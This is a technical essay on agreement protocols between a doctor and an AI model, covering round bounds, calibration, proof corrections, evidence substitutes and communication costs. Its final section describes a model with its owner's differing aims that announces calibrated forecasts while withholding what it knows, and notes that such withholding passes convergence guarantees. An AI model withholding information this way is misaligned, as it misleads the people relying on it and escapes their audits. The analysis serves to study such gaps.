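Suppose the parties still dispute more than a share δ of the cases after K rounds. Then each of the rounds from 2 to K has added more than εδT to the total utility. The total can't rise by more than T, so K − 1 must be less than 1/(εδ). It follows that after

1/(εδ) + 1

rounds, the parties agree in all but a share δ of the cases. If ε and δ are both 0.1, this is 101 rounds.

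The average conversation is much shorter. Every dispute adds at least ε, so there can be at most T/ε disputes over all cases and rounds, or an average of 1/ε per case. Adding the opening report and the first reply gives an average length of at most 1/ε + 2 rounds. In the example, this is 12 rounds, so the doctor would send at most about six messages per patient on average.

The limits on the number of rounds are lower still in the treat-or-wait example. A doctor with unbiased forecasts scores at least 0.7 per patient on average from round 2 onwards, because treating everyone would score that much. This leaves at most 0.3 to gain. By the same count, 32 rounds are enough for 90% of cases, and the average conversation lasts at most six rounds.

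These figures ignore calibration error. In a group of n cases, the sum of the forecasts may be off by f(n) in each of the d entries, so the speaker may misjudge the total utility of an action by up to Ldf(n). A gain compares two actions, and there are |A|² groups, where |A| is the number of actions. The total gain in a round may therefore fall short by up to

2Ld|A|² f(T/|A|²).

Collina and colleagues add up this shortfall for the two parties, divide by T and call the result γ(T). Their theorem gives a bound of 1/(2εδ − γ(T)) + 1 rounds, which would approach 51 in the example. But the proof adds up the gains over pairs of rounds and then counts every pair twice. The correct count gives

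1/(εδ − γ(T)/2) + 1.

As the calibration error goes to zero, this bound approaches 101. The paper's own corollary gives 1/(εδ) + 1 and allows γ(T) to be as large as εδ, but with that much error the correct bound is 2/(εδ) + 1, or 201. Collina and colleagues count the pairs correctly in *Collaborative Prediction*.

For a single conversation between two Bayesians with the same correct prior, the paper's bound is 3/(2εδ) + 1 rounds, or 151 in the example, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof relies on the same faulty count, but the bound is true because a direct argument gives a better one. A Bayesian's believed gain is also the expected gain under the prior, so each round raises the expected utility by at least ε times the probability that the speaker disputes the case. It follows that 1/(εδ) + 1 rounds are enough here too.

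None of these bounds grows with the number of possible outcomes or actions, because the utility of a decision is one number between 0 and 1 however many diagnoses are on the list. The squared error of a vector, by contrast, can be as high as d when summed over its entries. The numbers of outcomes and actions affect only how many cases the parties need before their calibration error is small.

The tolerance ε isn't squared, because utility is linear in the forecast. If the doctor's forecast is x below the 30% threshold, waiting gains x per patient, which is 0.2 at a forecast of 10% and 0.1 at 20%. When the parties exchange probabilities, closing a gap of x between their forecasts lowers the squared error by only x², so closing a gap of 0.1 lowers it by 0.01.

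The two bounds use ε differently, so a fair comparison has to adjust for this. For a yes-or-no outcome, forecasts within 0.05 of each other guarantee that neither party would lose more than 0.1 by taking the other's action. By the bound for probabilities, bringing the forecasts that close in 90% of the cases takes up to about 4,000 rounds, again ignoring calibration error. Reporting actions takes fewer rounds, at most 101, because it leaves the parties' beliefs about the patient further apart.

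### Which stopping rule the proof needs

Under the paper's definition of ε-agreement, a conversation continues if either party would lose more than ε by taking the other's action. The proof counts a gain of ε whenever the conversation continues, but this gain comes only from the forecast of the party who has just spoken. If only the other party objects, based on a forecast it made before hearing the latest report, the actual gain can be close to zero.

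Suppose the model forecasts a 60% chance of illness for each of 100 patients and reports "treat". The doctor forecasts 29% and answers "wait", and 29 of the patients are ill. Treating would lose only 0.01 in utility per patient by the doctor's forecast, while waiting would lose 0.3 by the model's. With ε at 0.1, the two-sided rule keeps all 100 conversations going. By the paper's lemma, total utility must then have risen by at least 10, but it has risen by only 1, from 70 to 71.

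With only two actions, the two-sided rule at most roughly doubles the number of rounds. This is because, from round 3 onwards, a party who objects to the latest report has just chosen its own action over the reported one, and that choice already counted as a gain of more than ε.

With more actions, the bound fails altogether. Suppose a computer draws 1,000 random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model sees the odd-numbered bits and the doctor sees the even-numbered ones. For every k from 1 to 1,000, the parties can bet on whether the sum of the first k bits is even or odd. A correct bet on the first k bits is worth 0.5 + k/2,000, and a wrong bet is worth 0.

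1. The model knows bit 1 and bets on it, which is worth 0.5005 for certain. Any bet on a longer run includes a bit that only the doctor knows, so it is a coin toss worth at most 0.5 on average.
2. The doctor learns bit 1 from the model's bet, adds bit 2 and bets on the sum of both, which is worth 0.501 for certain.
3. The model learns that sum, adds bit 3 and bets on the sum of the first three bits. The conversation continues in this way, one bit at a time.

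In round 2 the doctor would lose only 0.0005 by accepting the model's bet. But the doctor's bet is a coin toss according to the model's round 1 forecast, and taking it would lose 0.25. The same thing happens in every later round, with losses of at least 0.25. If ε is 0.1, the two-sided rule keeps the conversation going until round 1,001, although both parties are perfect Bayesians with the same prior and the paper's bound is 151. Using more bits can make the conversation arbitrarily long.

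The proof does work for a one-sided rule. The party whose turn it is first updates its forecast, and the conversation ends if, under the new forecast, accepting the other party's last action would lose at most ε. The parties then adopt that action. Both have reason to accept it, because its sender reported it as the best and the receiver considers it within ε of the best.

*Collaborative Prediction*, the follow-up paper from April 2025, doesn't settle which rule is right. Its parties always exchange a fixed number of reports. Collina and colleagues restate the lemma for disagreement on either side, relying on the earlier proof, and conclude that, given enough rounds, the parties must agree in most cases in at least one round. With 101 rounds and an ε of 0.1, the parties should agree in at least 90% of cases in some round, but in the betting example they don't agree in any of the first 1,000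 rounds. The paper's main result for actions still holds because the later steps use only the current speaker's forecast.

The one-sided rule can end a conversation too early. In the betting example, the conversation stops in round 2 with a bet worth about 0.5, although the parties could eventually have made one worth 1. Bedaywi and colleagues distinguish the first agreement from lasting agreement, which no further exchange of reports could change. They point out that parties can agree and then disagree again before they reach lasting agreement. The bounds above apply only to the first agreement, and lasting agreement in the betting example takes 1,000 rounds.

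### What the doctor has to get right

Nobody can check directly whether a doctor who reports only actions is decision-conversation-calibrated, because the condition concerns forecasts the doctor never states. Two parties can both choose well and still never agree, so it is not enough for the doctor's choices to turn out well.

Suppose 30 of 100 patients are ill, so that treating everyone and treating no one both earn a total of 70. The doctor forecasts 10% for every patient and always reports "wait", while the model forecasts 50% and always reports "treat". Neither has any regret, since the other's action would have earned just as much. But by each one's own forecast, switching to the other's action would lose 0.2 per patient, so neither switches. Collina and colleagues note that low swap regret doesn't guarantee unbiased forecasts, so they require both.

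The count of rounds depends on only one consequence of calibration, and a hospital could still check it. In each round, across the cases where a party rejects the other's action, the party's own choices must earn at least ε more on average than the other's action would have. The hospital needs the reports, the outcomes and the utility table to test this, but no forecasts. In the first treat-or-wait example, the doctor passes if 10 of the 100 patients are ill, because waiting earns 0.2 more per patient than treating. If 30 or 50 are ill, the doctor fails.

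As when the parties exchange probabilities, a doctor who fails can prevent agreement indefinitely, whatever algorithm the model uses.

### A forecasting algorithm for the model

The model can meet the condition with an algorithm from Noarov and colleagues. The algorithm takes a list of groups and keeps vector forecasts nearly unbiased in all of them, whatever the outcomes are. This is hard because the forecast partly determines which group a case belongs to.

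An adversary who can foresee the model's forecasts can make their bias grow with every case. In the treat-or-wait example, the adversary makes the patient ill whenever the model is about to report "wait" and healthy whenever it is about to report "treat". A forecast that leads to "wait" is at most 30%, so it is too low by at least 70 percentage points. A forecast that leads to "treat" is at least 30%, so it is too high by at least 30 percentage points.

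The algorithm avoids this by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Suppose the forecasts behind "wait" have so far been too low in total and those behind "treat" too high by the same amount. The algorithm can toss a coin to choose between 29% ("wait") and 31% ("treat"). If the patient is ill, the forecast is about 0.7 too low, which makes the bias worse if the model said "wait" and better if it said "treat". If the patient is healthy, the forecast is about 0.3 too high, which has the opposite effects. In both cases, the effects cancel on average. With more groups, the algorithm gives more weight to those with a larger bias and looks for a random choice that isn't expected to increase the weighted bias.

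Because of the random choices, the guarantee holds with high probability. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total bias in a group of n cases is of order √n, about what chance would produce even if the model knew the true probabilities. The running time is polynomial in the number of groups and the number of possible outcomes.

Collina and colleagues use this forecasting algorithm in Converse-Action, a procedure that follows the same steps as Converse but reports the best response to each forecast instead of the forecast itself. It keeps one copy of the forecasting algorithm for each of its rounds after the first, with a group for each pair of actions. The conversation ends with the doctor's action if that action matches the model's last action or is within ε of being as good according to the model's last forecast.

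This check uses the forecast that the model made before it heard the doctor's action, but the proof needs the one made afterward. The model should therefore obtain the new forecast first and then use it to check whether the doctor's action is within ε of the best. It should also count the case in the record of that round's copy even if the conversation ends there, because the forecasts must be unbiased over all cases that reach the round.

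As with the algorithm for probabilities, the model's later messages no longer depend directly on the scan or the laboratory values. Noarov and colleagues' algorithm can partly fix this, because its groups can also depend on features. For example, a hospital could require forecasts to be unbiased for suspicious scans and clear scans separately. With four actions, this would raise the number of groups per round from 16 to 32.

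The same algorithm can produce forecasts for several decision makers with different utility tables by adding groups for each table. The error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of tables. A hospital's doctors therefore wouldn't all have to agree on how bad an unnecessary treatment is, but the model would need each doctor's table.

### How many cases it takes

If both parties run Converse-Action, the theorem requires a number of cases of order

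L²d³|A|⁵/(ε²δ²),

multiplied by a factor that grows slowly as the permitted probability of failure shrinks. With L = 1, three possible diagnoses, four actions, and ε and δ both at 0.1, this is about 2.8 × 10⁸ cases, leaving out that factor and an unspecified constant. A doctor who sees 6,000 patients a year would need about 46,000 years.

Many doctors could pool their cases, because the theorem covers the whole series of conversations and does not require the human to be the same person each time. Ten thousand doctors with 6,000 patients each would have enough cases in under five years, again leaving out the constant. They would need to share one utility table, or the number of groups would multiply. The guarantee would apply only to the pooled cases as a whole, so the share δ of long conversations could mostly involve patients of a few doctors who forecast badly.

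The tolerances contribute the smaller factor in this number, 1/(ε²δ²) or 10,000, because the bias per case shrinks like 1/√T and has to be small compared with εδ. The other factor, about 28,000, comes from the numbers of diagnoses and actions and grows quickly with them. With ten of each, the theorem requires 10¹² cases.

A more careful proof would need fewer cases. Collina and colleagues allow each of the |A|² groups a bias of order √T, as if every group contained all T cases, but the original guarantee from Noarov and colleagues depends on the size of the group. Using that guarantee would reduce the number of cases to order L²d²|A|²/(ε²δ²), apart from logarithmic factors. For ten diagnoses and ten actions, that is 10⁸ instead of 10¹². For three diagnoses and four actions, it is 1.4 million, but the logarithmic factors could multiply that number by several hundred and cancel most of the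 improvement.

Parties whose forecasts are already unbiased need far fewer cases, because only chance errors have to average out. If the patients are independent of each other, the actual gain in a round typically differs from the believed gain by at most about √T. With ε and δ at 0.1, the required gain is 0.01T, and the difference is at most about half of that once T reaches 40,000, or about seven years of one doctor's patients. The theorem requires many more cases because it assumes nothing about the patients or the initial quality of either party's forecasts.

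## When an agreed decision is also a good one

Suppose the doctor sees one fair coin flip, the model sees another, and the patient is ill exactly when the coins differ. Neither coin alone gives any information about the patient, so both immediately report a 50% chance of illness. Their forecasts are equal, calibrated and common knowledge, and further reports would change nothing. Under the doctor's utility table, they agree to test every patient, for an average utility of 0.85. If they showed each other their coins, they would know who was ill and could treat the ill and leave the healthy alone, for a utility of 1.

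This failure depends on an exact tie, and Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such ties are rare. If the model's coin landed heads 51% of the time, the doctor would report 49% after seeing heads and 51% after seeing tails, and the model could work out the doctor's coin. But a doctor who rounds to the nearest ten per cent would report 50% in either case, and a doctor who reports only actions would order the test in either case.

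Milder versions of this seem likely in medicine. A slow pulse can be a warning sign in one patient and normal in a trained athlete. If the model has the pulse and the doctor has heard about the training, the doctor's information is weak evidence about illness by itself, but it changes how the pulse should be interpreted.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

The coins are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who already has the other. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, prove that agreement is accurate when the evidence has the opposite property. Take any set S of observations the doctor might have made and any set T that the model might have made, and suppose everyone knows that the true observations lie in S and T. Their condition, called rectangle substitutes, requires that for every such S and T,

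gain from the doctor's exact observation, given the model's ≤ gain from the doctor's exact observation alone,

where the gain is the average reduction in squared error. With the two coins, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0. For evidence that meets the condition, suppose half of all patients are ill and each party has a test that is right for 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy, with independent errors. One test lowers the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, a gain of 0.09. Adding the other test lowers it to about 0.118, a gain of only 0.042.

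Under this condition, if the average squared gap between the two forecasts is at most 4ε, each forecast has an average squared distance of at most 10ε^(1/3) from the pooled forecast, the one the parties would make if they combined all their evidence. This bound holds regardless of which messages led them to agree.

To prove this, Frongillo and colleagues divide the model's possible forecasts into narrow intervals and imagine the doctor learning the model's evidence in two stages. The doctor first learns which interval contains the model's forecast. This changes the doctor's forecast little, because the two forecasts are close and the doctor could usually have guessed the interval. The doctor then learns everything else the model knows. An outsider who knew only the interval would change their forecast by at most the interval's width at this second stage, and the substitutes condition implies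 that the doctor's forecast changes no more than that on average. Narrowing the intervals makes them harder to guess but leaves less to learn afterwards, and choosing the width that best balances these effects gives the cube root.

The cube root makes the guarantee weak in practice. For forecasts that always differ by 0.1, ε is 0.0025 and the bound is 1.36, which guarantees nothing. For the bound to fall to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points, the two forecasts can differ by only about 0.006 percentage points.

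The substitutes condition also makes a long conversation unnecessary. Suppose the model starts by reporting its exact forecast. An outsider who heard only that number would adopt it, and wouldn't change it after learning the rest of the model's evidence. Under this condition, the doctor wouldn't learn anything more from that evidence either. So one exact report gives the doctor the pooled forecast, and a rounded one gives nearly that. Frongillo and colleagues show that messages totalling on the order of log(1/ε) bits are enough for an accuracy of ε.

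They also prove that when the condition holds, parties who have come close to agreement can't later disagree widely, as they can in general. And if the evidence violates the condition by at most a small amount δ on average, for every way of dividing the observations into rectangles, they show that the error bound rises by only δ.

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) assumes that the two parties' evidence is independent given the outcome. Among ill patients, for example, the scan must give no information about what the doctor noticed, and the same must hold among healthy patients. The paper measures evidence by mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which the evidence reduces uncertainty about the outcome. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

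Suppose the parties' observations are independent given the outcome and, after some messages, neither party's remaining private evidence would add more than ε bits by itself. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the evidence of both together would then add at most 2ε bits. Because of the independence, knowing one party's evidence can't increase what the other's adds, so the total is at most the sum of the two. The observations stay independent given the outcome as messages are exchanged, because each message depends only on its sender's observation and what both parties have already heard. The bound fails in the coin example, where each party would add 0 bits alone but the two together would add 1 bit, because the coins aren't independent given the outcome.

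Two pieces of evidence can be substitutes by one measure and complements by another. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and each party has a test that detects every case but wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, independently of the other test. The first test lowers the average squared error by 0.0008 and the second lowers it by a further 0.0041, because a positive result matters most when the other test is also positive. The tests are therefore complements when measured by squared error. They are substitutes when measured in bits, because the first test adds 0.033 bits of information and the second adds 0.028. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which restates the theorem of Frongillo and colleagues, calls their condition "a particular notion of informational substitutes". Their theorem extends to many other error measures, including the one that corresponds to bits.

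Independence given the outcome is a strong assumption for a doctor's and a model's observations. A severe illness may produce both a clearer sign and a clearer scan, so the two can be correlated among people who are ill. Among healthy people, athletic training and pulse are correlated.

### Doing as well as the best simple rule

In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues set a less demanding accuracy target instead of restricting the evidence. The agreed forecasts need only be as accurate as the best rule in a chosen class of rules that use both parties' features. One such class is linear rules, which add up weighted features. Many clinical risk scores work in much the same way, adding points for age, symptoms and laboratory values.

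Each party also has a class of rules that use only its own features. The two classes must together satisfy the weak learning condition: for every distribution of cases, if some joint rule has an average squared error at least γ below that of the best constant forecast, then some rule in the doctor's class or the model's must beat that constant by at least w(γ). The function w is fixed, increasing, and positive whenever γ is. A single party's rule may be much worse than the joint rule, as long as it has some advantage over the constant forecast.

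The parties must also have no conversation swap regret, which is a stricter condition than conversation calibration. For instance, on the cases where the doctor reported 0.6 just after the model reported 0.4, no rule in the doctor's class may predict more accurately than the doctor's report of 0.6.

Suppose for now that the parties report exactly the same forecasts in two consecutive rounds. The proof then works as follows.

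1. Take all the cases in which both report some value v. The absence of swap regret means that neither party has a rule that beats v on these cases. The classes include constant forecasts, so v is also the best constant.
2. If a joint rule beat v on these cases by γ, weak learning would give one of the parties a rule that beats v by w(γ). Step 1 excludes this.
3. No joint rule therefore beats v in any such group, and so none beats the agreed forecasts overall.

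This is a form of boosting, a machine-learning technique that builds an accurate predictor from rules that are only slightly better than guessing.

Real parties agree only approximately, and in different rounds for different patients. Collina and colleagues therefore run every conversation for a fixed number of rounds, K. If K is large enough, the forecasts in some round will be close to the previous ones for most patients, and the small differences raise the final error slightly. Nobody knows in advance which round this will be, but later rounds can't substantially increase the squared error, so the parties can use the forecasts from the last round.

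A party can meet the swap-regret condition with an arrangement like Converse, except that each copy of the learning algorithm also uses the party's features, so the model's later messages still depend on the scan.

### Linear rules

Linear rules satisfy weak learning with w(γ) = γ²/(16C²), where C limits the size of each party's weighted sum. If a joint linear rule beats always forecasting the average outcome by γ, its forecasts have a covariance of at least γ/2 with the outcome. The rule is the sum of the doctor's part and the model's part, so at least one part has a covariance of γ/4 or more. That part may be too noisy to use at full size, but a scaled-down version beats forecasting the average by γ²/(16C²).

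Most of the value can come from combining the features. Suppose someone flips ten fair coins, and a patient is ill if the tenth lands heads. The doctor's feature is the number of heads in the first nine flips, and the model's is the number in all ten. Subtracting the doctor's number from the model's shows whether the patient is ill, so a linear rule on both features is always right. The doctor alone can only predict a 50% chance of illness. The model alone predicts 60% if six of the ten coins landed heads. Over all outcomes, its average squared error is 0.225, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

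The doctor's opening forecast is always 50%, so no formula for combining it with the model's can do better than the model's forecast alone. But once the doctor hears the model's forecast of 60%, he or she knows that six coins landed heads and can subtract that number. Collina and colleagues use a similar cancellation of noise to show that interaction is necessary even when the best forecasts are all linear.

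The two pieces of evidence here are far from substitutes, since the doctor's number is worth nothing alone but 0.225 to someone who has the model's number. With 100 coins, the model's own advantage falls to 0.0025, while the joint rule still gains 0.25. If the features are rescaled to a fixed range, the joint rule needs larger weights as the number of coins grows, which is why the theorem needs the limit C. Collina and colleagues prove that without this limit no function w works for all distributions, and that the dependence on γ² can't be improved.

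The result also applies to a single conversation between two Bayesians with a common and correct prior. After K rounds, their average squared error exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most order C/K^(1/6), whatever the prior is. If C = 1 and constant factors are ignored, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 would take a million rounds. For parties who learn from T cases, the bound on the average excess shrinks like 1/T^(1/56), so halving it takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as many cases. These bounds show that the error approaches the target, but they are too loose for a hospital to estimate how long that takes.

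### Why the conditions can't simply be dropped

Collina and colleagues show that if no function w satisfies weak learning for some choice of classes, there are cases where neither party can improve on a constant forecast but a joint rule can. The two coins are such a case if the joint class includes the rule "ill if the coins differ". Both parties report 50%, and neither has any swap regret. A hospital that checked each party separately would find nothing wrong, because only someone who sees both coins can tell what the parties are missing.

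With linear rules as the benchmark, the theorem applies to the two coins but guarantees nothing useful. No linear rule predicts the outcome better than a constant guess of 50%, so the parties meet their target by agreeing on 50%. The guarantee is only as good as the best rule in the benchmark class, and a class with more powerful rules may not satisfy the weak learning condition.

The parties also need to avoid swap regret, not just do well on average. Suppose the doctor and the model each see one fair coin, and the patient's risk is 0% if both land tails, 50% if one lands heads and 100% if both do. The model forecasts 25% or 75% from its own coin. The best rule based on the doctor's coin has the same average error, so neither party alone could do better overall than the model's forecasts. But among the patients forecast at 25%, the doctor's coin separates those at no risk from those at 50%.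 Swap regret is measured within this group, so it reveals the missing information. Collina and colleagues prove the general point for linear rules.

Weak learning follows from a version of the substitutes condition for classes of rules. This version requires that the gain from the best joint rule be at most the sum of the gains from each party's best rule. One party must then achieve at least half the joint gain, so weak learning holds with w(γ) = γ/2. The converse is false, because linear rules can satisfy weak learning without satisfying this version of substitutes.

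### What action reports lose

Collina and colleagues extend the result to parties who report actions. The weak learning condition now concerns utility. If a joint rule earns γ more than always taking the best single action, some rule in one party's class must earn at least w(γ) more than that action. Each party's forecasts must also be unbiased in every group of cases that share its own action, the other party's last action, and the action that a given rule in its class would have chosen. If both conditions hold, then with enough cases and rounds the final actions earn nearly as much as the best joint rule.

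This version of weak learning can fail even with simple evidence. In the earlier example, testing is the best choice at every forecast either party can have, so neither party alone can do better than testing everyone. But with their evidence pooled, treatment is sometimes the better choice. Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem doesn't apply either. The parties' evidence is independent given the outcome, as the theorem requires, but they agree on the action while each still has information that would change the other's forecast.

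The example with three coin flips from Shi and colleagues, a task they call chained parity, shows what probability reports would add. The model sees flips 1 and 3, the doctor sees flip 2, and one of two drugs is right for the patient. The probability that it is drug A starts at 0.5 and changes three times:

- up 0.20 if flip 1 is heads, down 0.20 if it is tails;
- up 0.15 if flips 1 and 2 contain an even number of tails, down 0.15 otherwise;
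- up 0.10 if all three flips contain an even number of tails, down 0.10 otherwise.

If flip 1 is heads, exact probability reports develop like this:

| Flip 2 | Flip 3 | Round 1 (model) | Round 2 (doctor) | Round 3 (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Heads | Tails | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Tails | Heads | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tails | Tails | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

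The model's opening report reveals flip 1. The doctor's reply reveals flip 2, which the model combines with flip 3 to reach the pooled forecast. If flip 1 is tails, each probability p in the table becomes 1 − p.

With action reports, the parties always repeat the action that flip 1 suggests, because the doctor's 0.85 and 0.55 both favour drug A. In the third row of the table, drug B would have been better. That row and its counterpart when flip 1 is tails make up the quarter of cases in which the agreed action is wrong.

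These mistakes do little harm, because drug A still has a 45% chance of being right in the third row. The action reports lead to the right drug for 70% of patients, and the pooled forecast would raise this only to 72.5%. The theorem requires only that the first weight exceed the second, and some other weights that meet this condition make the loss much larger. With weights of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.46, the action reports lead to the right drug for 52% of patients, and the pooled forecast would do so for 96%.

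Probability reports recover the whole difference only if they are precise enough. With the new weights and heads on flip 1, the doctor's reply is 53% or 51%. Rounded to the nearest ten per cent, both are 50%, so the reports help the model no more than actions would. Shi and colleagues assume exact reports and weights for which every sequence of flips gives a different total. In their example, each weight is half the previous one, so with ten flips the reports must distinguish steps of about 0.001. They also trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on a five-round version of the task. The error of the networks that exchanged probabilities closely followed the theoretical error, while the networks that exchanged actions stopped improving.

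### How bad an agreed action can be

The parity example becomes more extreme with larger numbers. Suppose the doctor and the model each hold a random number from 0 to 99 and must name the last two digits of the sum. A correct answer is worth 0.99, or 1 if it is 00. Whatever number a party holds, all hundred answers are equally likely, so the small bonus makes 00 the best guess. The parties agree on 00 immediately and never have a reason to change it. They earn 0.01 on average, but would earn at least 0.99 if each sent the other its number, which takes seven bits.

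Bedaywi and colleagues use games of this kind to show how badly agreement can perform. They also prove a limit on how bad it can be, provided that no reward is negative and the agreement is lasting. If some protocol of c bits can earn α, lasting agreement earns at least

α / 2^(c/2).

For c = 2 this is half of α, and for c = 14 it is less than 1% of it.

The proof starts from the good protocol. Its messages divide all pairs of observations into at most 2^c blocks. Each block combines a set of the doctor's observations with a set of the model's, and has one action. In lasting agreement, each party rates the agreed action at least as highly as any block's action, whatever it has observed. So a block's action earns no more within the block than the agreed action earns over all cases where the doctor's observation is in the block's set, and no more than it earns over all cases where the model's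 observation is in the block's set. Combining these two limits across the blocks gives the square root of 2^c.

Lasting agreement can take a very long time to reach. Suppose the doctor and the model each hold a number from 1 to 100. The two numbers are either equal or differ by one, and the doctor and the model must decide which. Any particular equal pair, such as 50 and 50, is 1.5 times as likely as any particular unequal pair, such as 50 and 51. Someone who holds 50 says "different", because the other number could be 49 or 51 as well as 50, which leaves equality a 43% chance. Only someone who holds 1 or 100 says "equal", since they have just one neighbouring number to consider and equality has a 60% chance.

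If both parties hold 50, they immediately agree on "different", which is wrong. Once both have said it, they know that neither holds 1 or 100. The numbers 2 and 99 are now the ends of the range, so another "different" from both rules them out too. Each repetition adds information, as with the muddy children, but it takes 49 of these exchanges before the parties can say "equal". The expected number of exchanges grows in proportion to the length of the range. Yet two bits are enough to solve the problem. Each party says whether its number is odd or even, and the numbers are equal exactly when the answers match.

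### Choosing the messages in advance

The message "odd" is neither a forecast nor a recommended action. Bedaywi and colleagues ask whether a computer can find useful messages like this in general. They assume that the computer is given the probability of every pair of observations and the value of each action for each pair. A third person, who sees only the messages, takes the action. Their protocol replaces each exact observation with a rough description.

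1. The computer chooses a list of sets of the doctor's possible observations and a list of sets of the model's.
2. Each party reports, with one bit per set, which of its sets contain its observation.
3. The third person takes the action with the highest expected reward given these answers.

In a coarse version of the problem, observations with the same answers share their average reward. The computer chooses the sets so that, for any action and any block of observations, the block contributes nearly the same amount to the expected reward in the coarse version as in the original. Any short protocol then earns almost as much in the coarse version as in the original, and no protocol can earn more in the coarse version than reporting all the answers. Reporting them earns exactly the same in the original problem, because the coarse rewards are averages of the original rewards.

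If c bits are enough to earn α when computing time doesn't matter, this protocol earns at least α − δ with a number of bits of order

2^c × min(m, 2^c) / δ²,

where m is the number of actions. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible observations, n, and the computing time is polynomial in n, m and 1/δ. It assumes that the squared rewards, added up over all actions, average at most 1, as they do when exactly one action is right and worth 1.

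For the game with equal or neighbouring numbers, c and m are both 2. With δ at 0.1, the bound is 800 bits, ignoring the unspecified constant, though each party could send its entire number in seven bits. The protocol may need far fewer bits than the bound, but the bound guarantees a saving only if observations are longer than several hundred bits. An observation of 800 bits has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, and no computer could process a table that large. So when the computation is feasible, sending the whole observation will usually take fewer bits than the bound.

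Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a perfect protocol with fewer than about 2^c/4 bits, so the exponential dependence on c is unavoidable for perfect decisions. This bound grows with c at the same rate as the upper bound when the number of actions is fixed. The proof uses graph colouring, in which neighbouring points of a network must receive different colours. Suppose the doctor and the model each have a point, and must decide whether the two points are the same or neighbours. With q colours, the doctor can send the colour of one point and the model can reply whether the other point has the same colour, which takes about 1 + log₂ q bits. For example, if the points are the numbers from 1 to 100 and consecutive numbers are neighbours, "odd" and "even" can be the two colours. Conversely, any perfect protocol of ℓ bits yields a colouring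 with at most 2^ℓ colours, and finding a colouring is hard even when many more colours are allowed than necessary. The result covers only perfect decisions, so it leaves open whether a computer could find shorter protocols that lose a small δ.

Weak learning implies that a short protocol exists. When the parties exchange their best actions and could still gain more than γ, the exchange raises their expected utility by at least w(γ). They can therefore come within γ of a perfect utility of 1 in about (1 − γ)/w(γ) exchanges, regardless of the number of possible observations. Bedaywi and colleagues conclude that their protocol works under weaker assumptions about the problem than the results on agreement do. They acknowledge that the exact guarantees aren't comparable. Their protocol is measured against the best possible decision, while that of Collina and colleagues is measured against a class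 of rules but can learn from experience without knowing the joint distribution.

For a doctor and a model, that distribution is the main obstacle. Someone would have to list everything the doctor might notice and estimate how often each observation occurs with every possible scan. A smell that the doctor can't encode as an input to the model will be just as hard to include in that list.

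## When the human and the model want different outcomes

So far, the doctor and the model have had the same goal for the patient. In practice, a hospital may build a model that gives more weight to costs than the doctor does, or a drug company may supply one that favours its own products. Exchanging evidence can't remove such a difference in values, and the difference also gives each party an incentive to distort its reports.

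### Where the proof needs a single utility function

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina and colleagues have both parties use the human's utility function to choose actions. Every disputed report therefore raises the same total, which can't rise forever. If each party has its own utility function, there are two totals, and a report that raises one may lower the other.

Take the earlier example in which both parties put the probability of illness at 70%, but the doctor values treating a healthy patient at 0.5 and the model's owner at 0.3. For 100 such patients, of whom 70 are ill, the totals are:

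| Report for all 100 patients | Total by the doctor's table | Total by the owner's table |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 85 | 79 |
| Test further | 83 | 83 |

When the model answers "treat" with "test further", the owner gains 4 and the doctor loses 2. When the doctor changes the report back, the doctor gains 2 and the owner loses 4. Adding the two totals doesn't help, because the sum rises by 2 and then falls by 2. With a tolerance ε of 0.01, the parties would repeat these two reports forever, even though both have perfect forecasts.

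Small differences in values do less harm. Let η be the largest difference between the two tables in how much better one action is than another for the same outcome. A gain of ε by one table is then a gain of at least ε − η by the other, so the proof still works if ε is larger than η. If ε is 0.1 and η is 0.02, the average number of disputes per case is at most about 13, ignoring calibration error, compared with 10 when the tables are identical. In the example η is 0.2, so the proof gives no guarantee for tolerances of 0.2 or less.

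The proof for probability reports tracks squared error, not utility, and squared error is the same for both parties whatever they want. But the proof applies to the forecasts that the parties announce, and a party with its own aims may announce a forecast it doesn't believe.

### Calibrated reports that withhold information

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants just verdicts and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without further evidence the judge would acquit everyone.

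The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result truthfully. The best investigation for the prosecutor always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates 3 in 7 of the innocent. For 100 defendants, it produces these results:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Exonerating | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

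The judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions. No calibrated messages could produce a higher conviction rate. Calibrated forecasts must average 30%, and the average would exceed 30% if more than 60% of defendants had a forecast of at least 50%.

The judge gains nothing from this investigation, because following the prosecutor's evidence gives the right verdict for 70 of the 100 defendants, and so would acquitting everyone. With a fully informative investigation, all 100 verdicts would be right.

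Suppose a model can identify every guilty defendant but announces 0.5 for 60 defendants and 0 for the other 40, as in the table. A judge with no other evidence can only repeat these forecasts. Both parties are then conversation-calibrated, and they agree in round 2. Their average squared error is 0.15, lower than the 0.21 for a constant forecast of 30%. However, the model could have announced forecasts with no error. The convergence theorem holds, but it compares the final forecasts only with the ones the model announced, so a guarantee of this kind doesn't cover information the model withheld.

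This model would fail the stronger condition in *Collaborative Prediction*, no conversation swap regret, if the comparison class includes a rule that separates the guilty from the innocent. That rule would predict far better than the model does for the defendants it reports at 0.5. But an auditor needs the model's inputs as well as its reports to check this.

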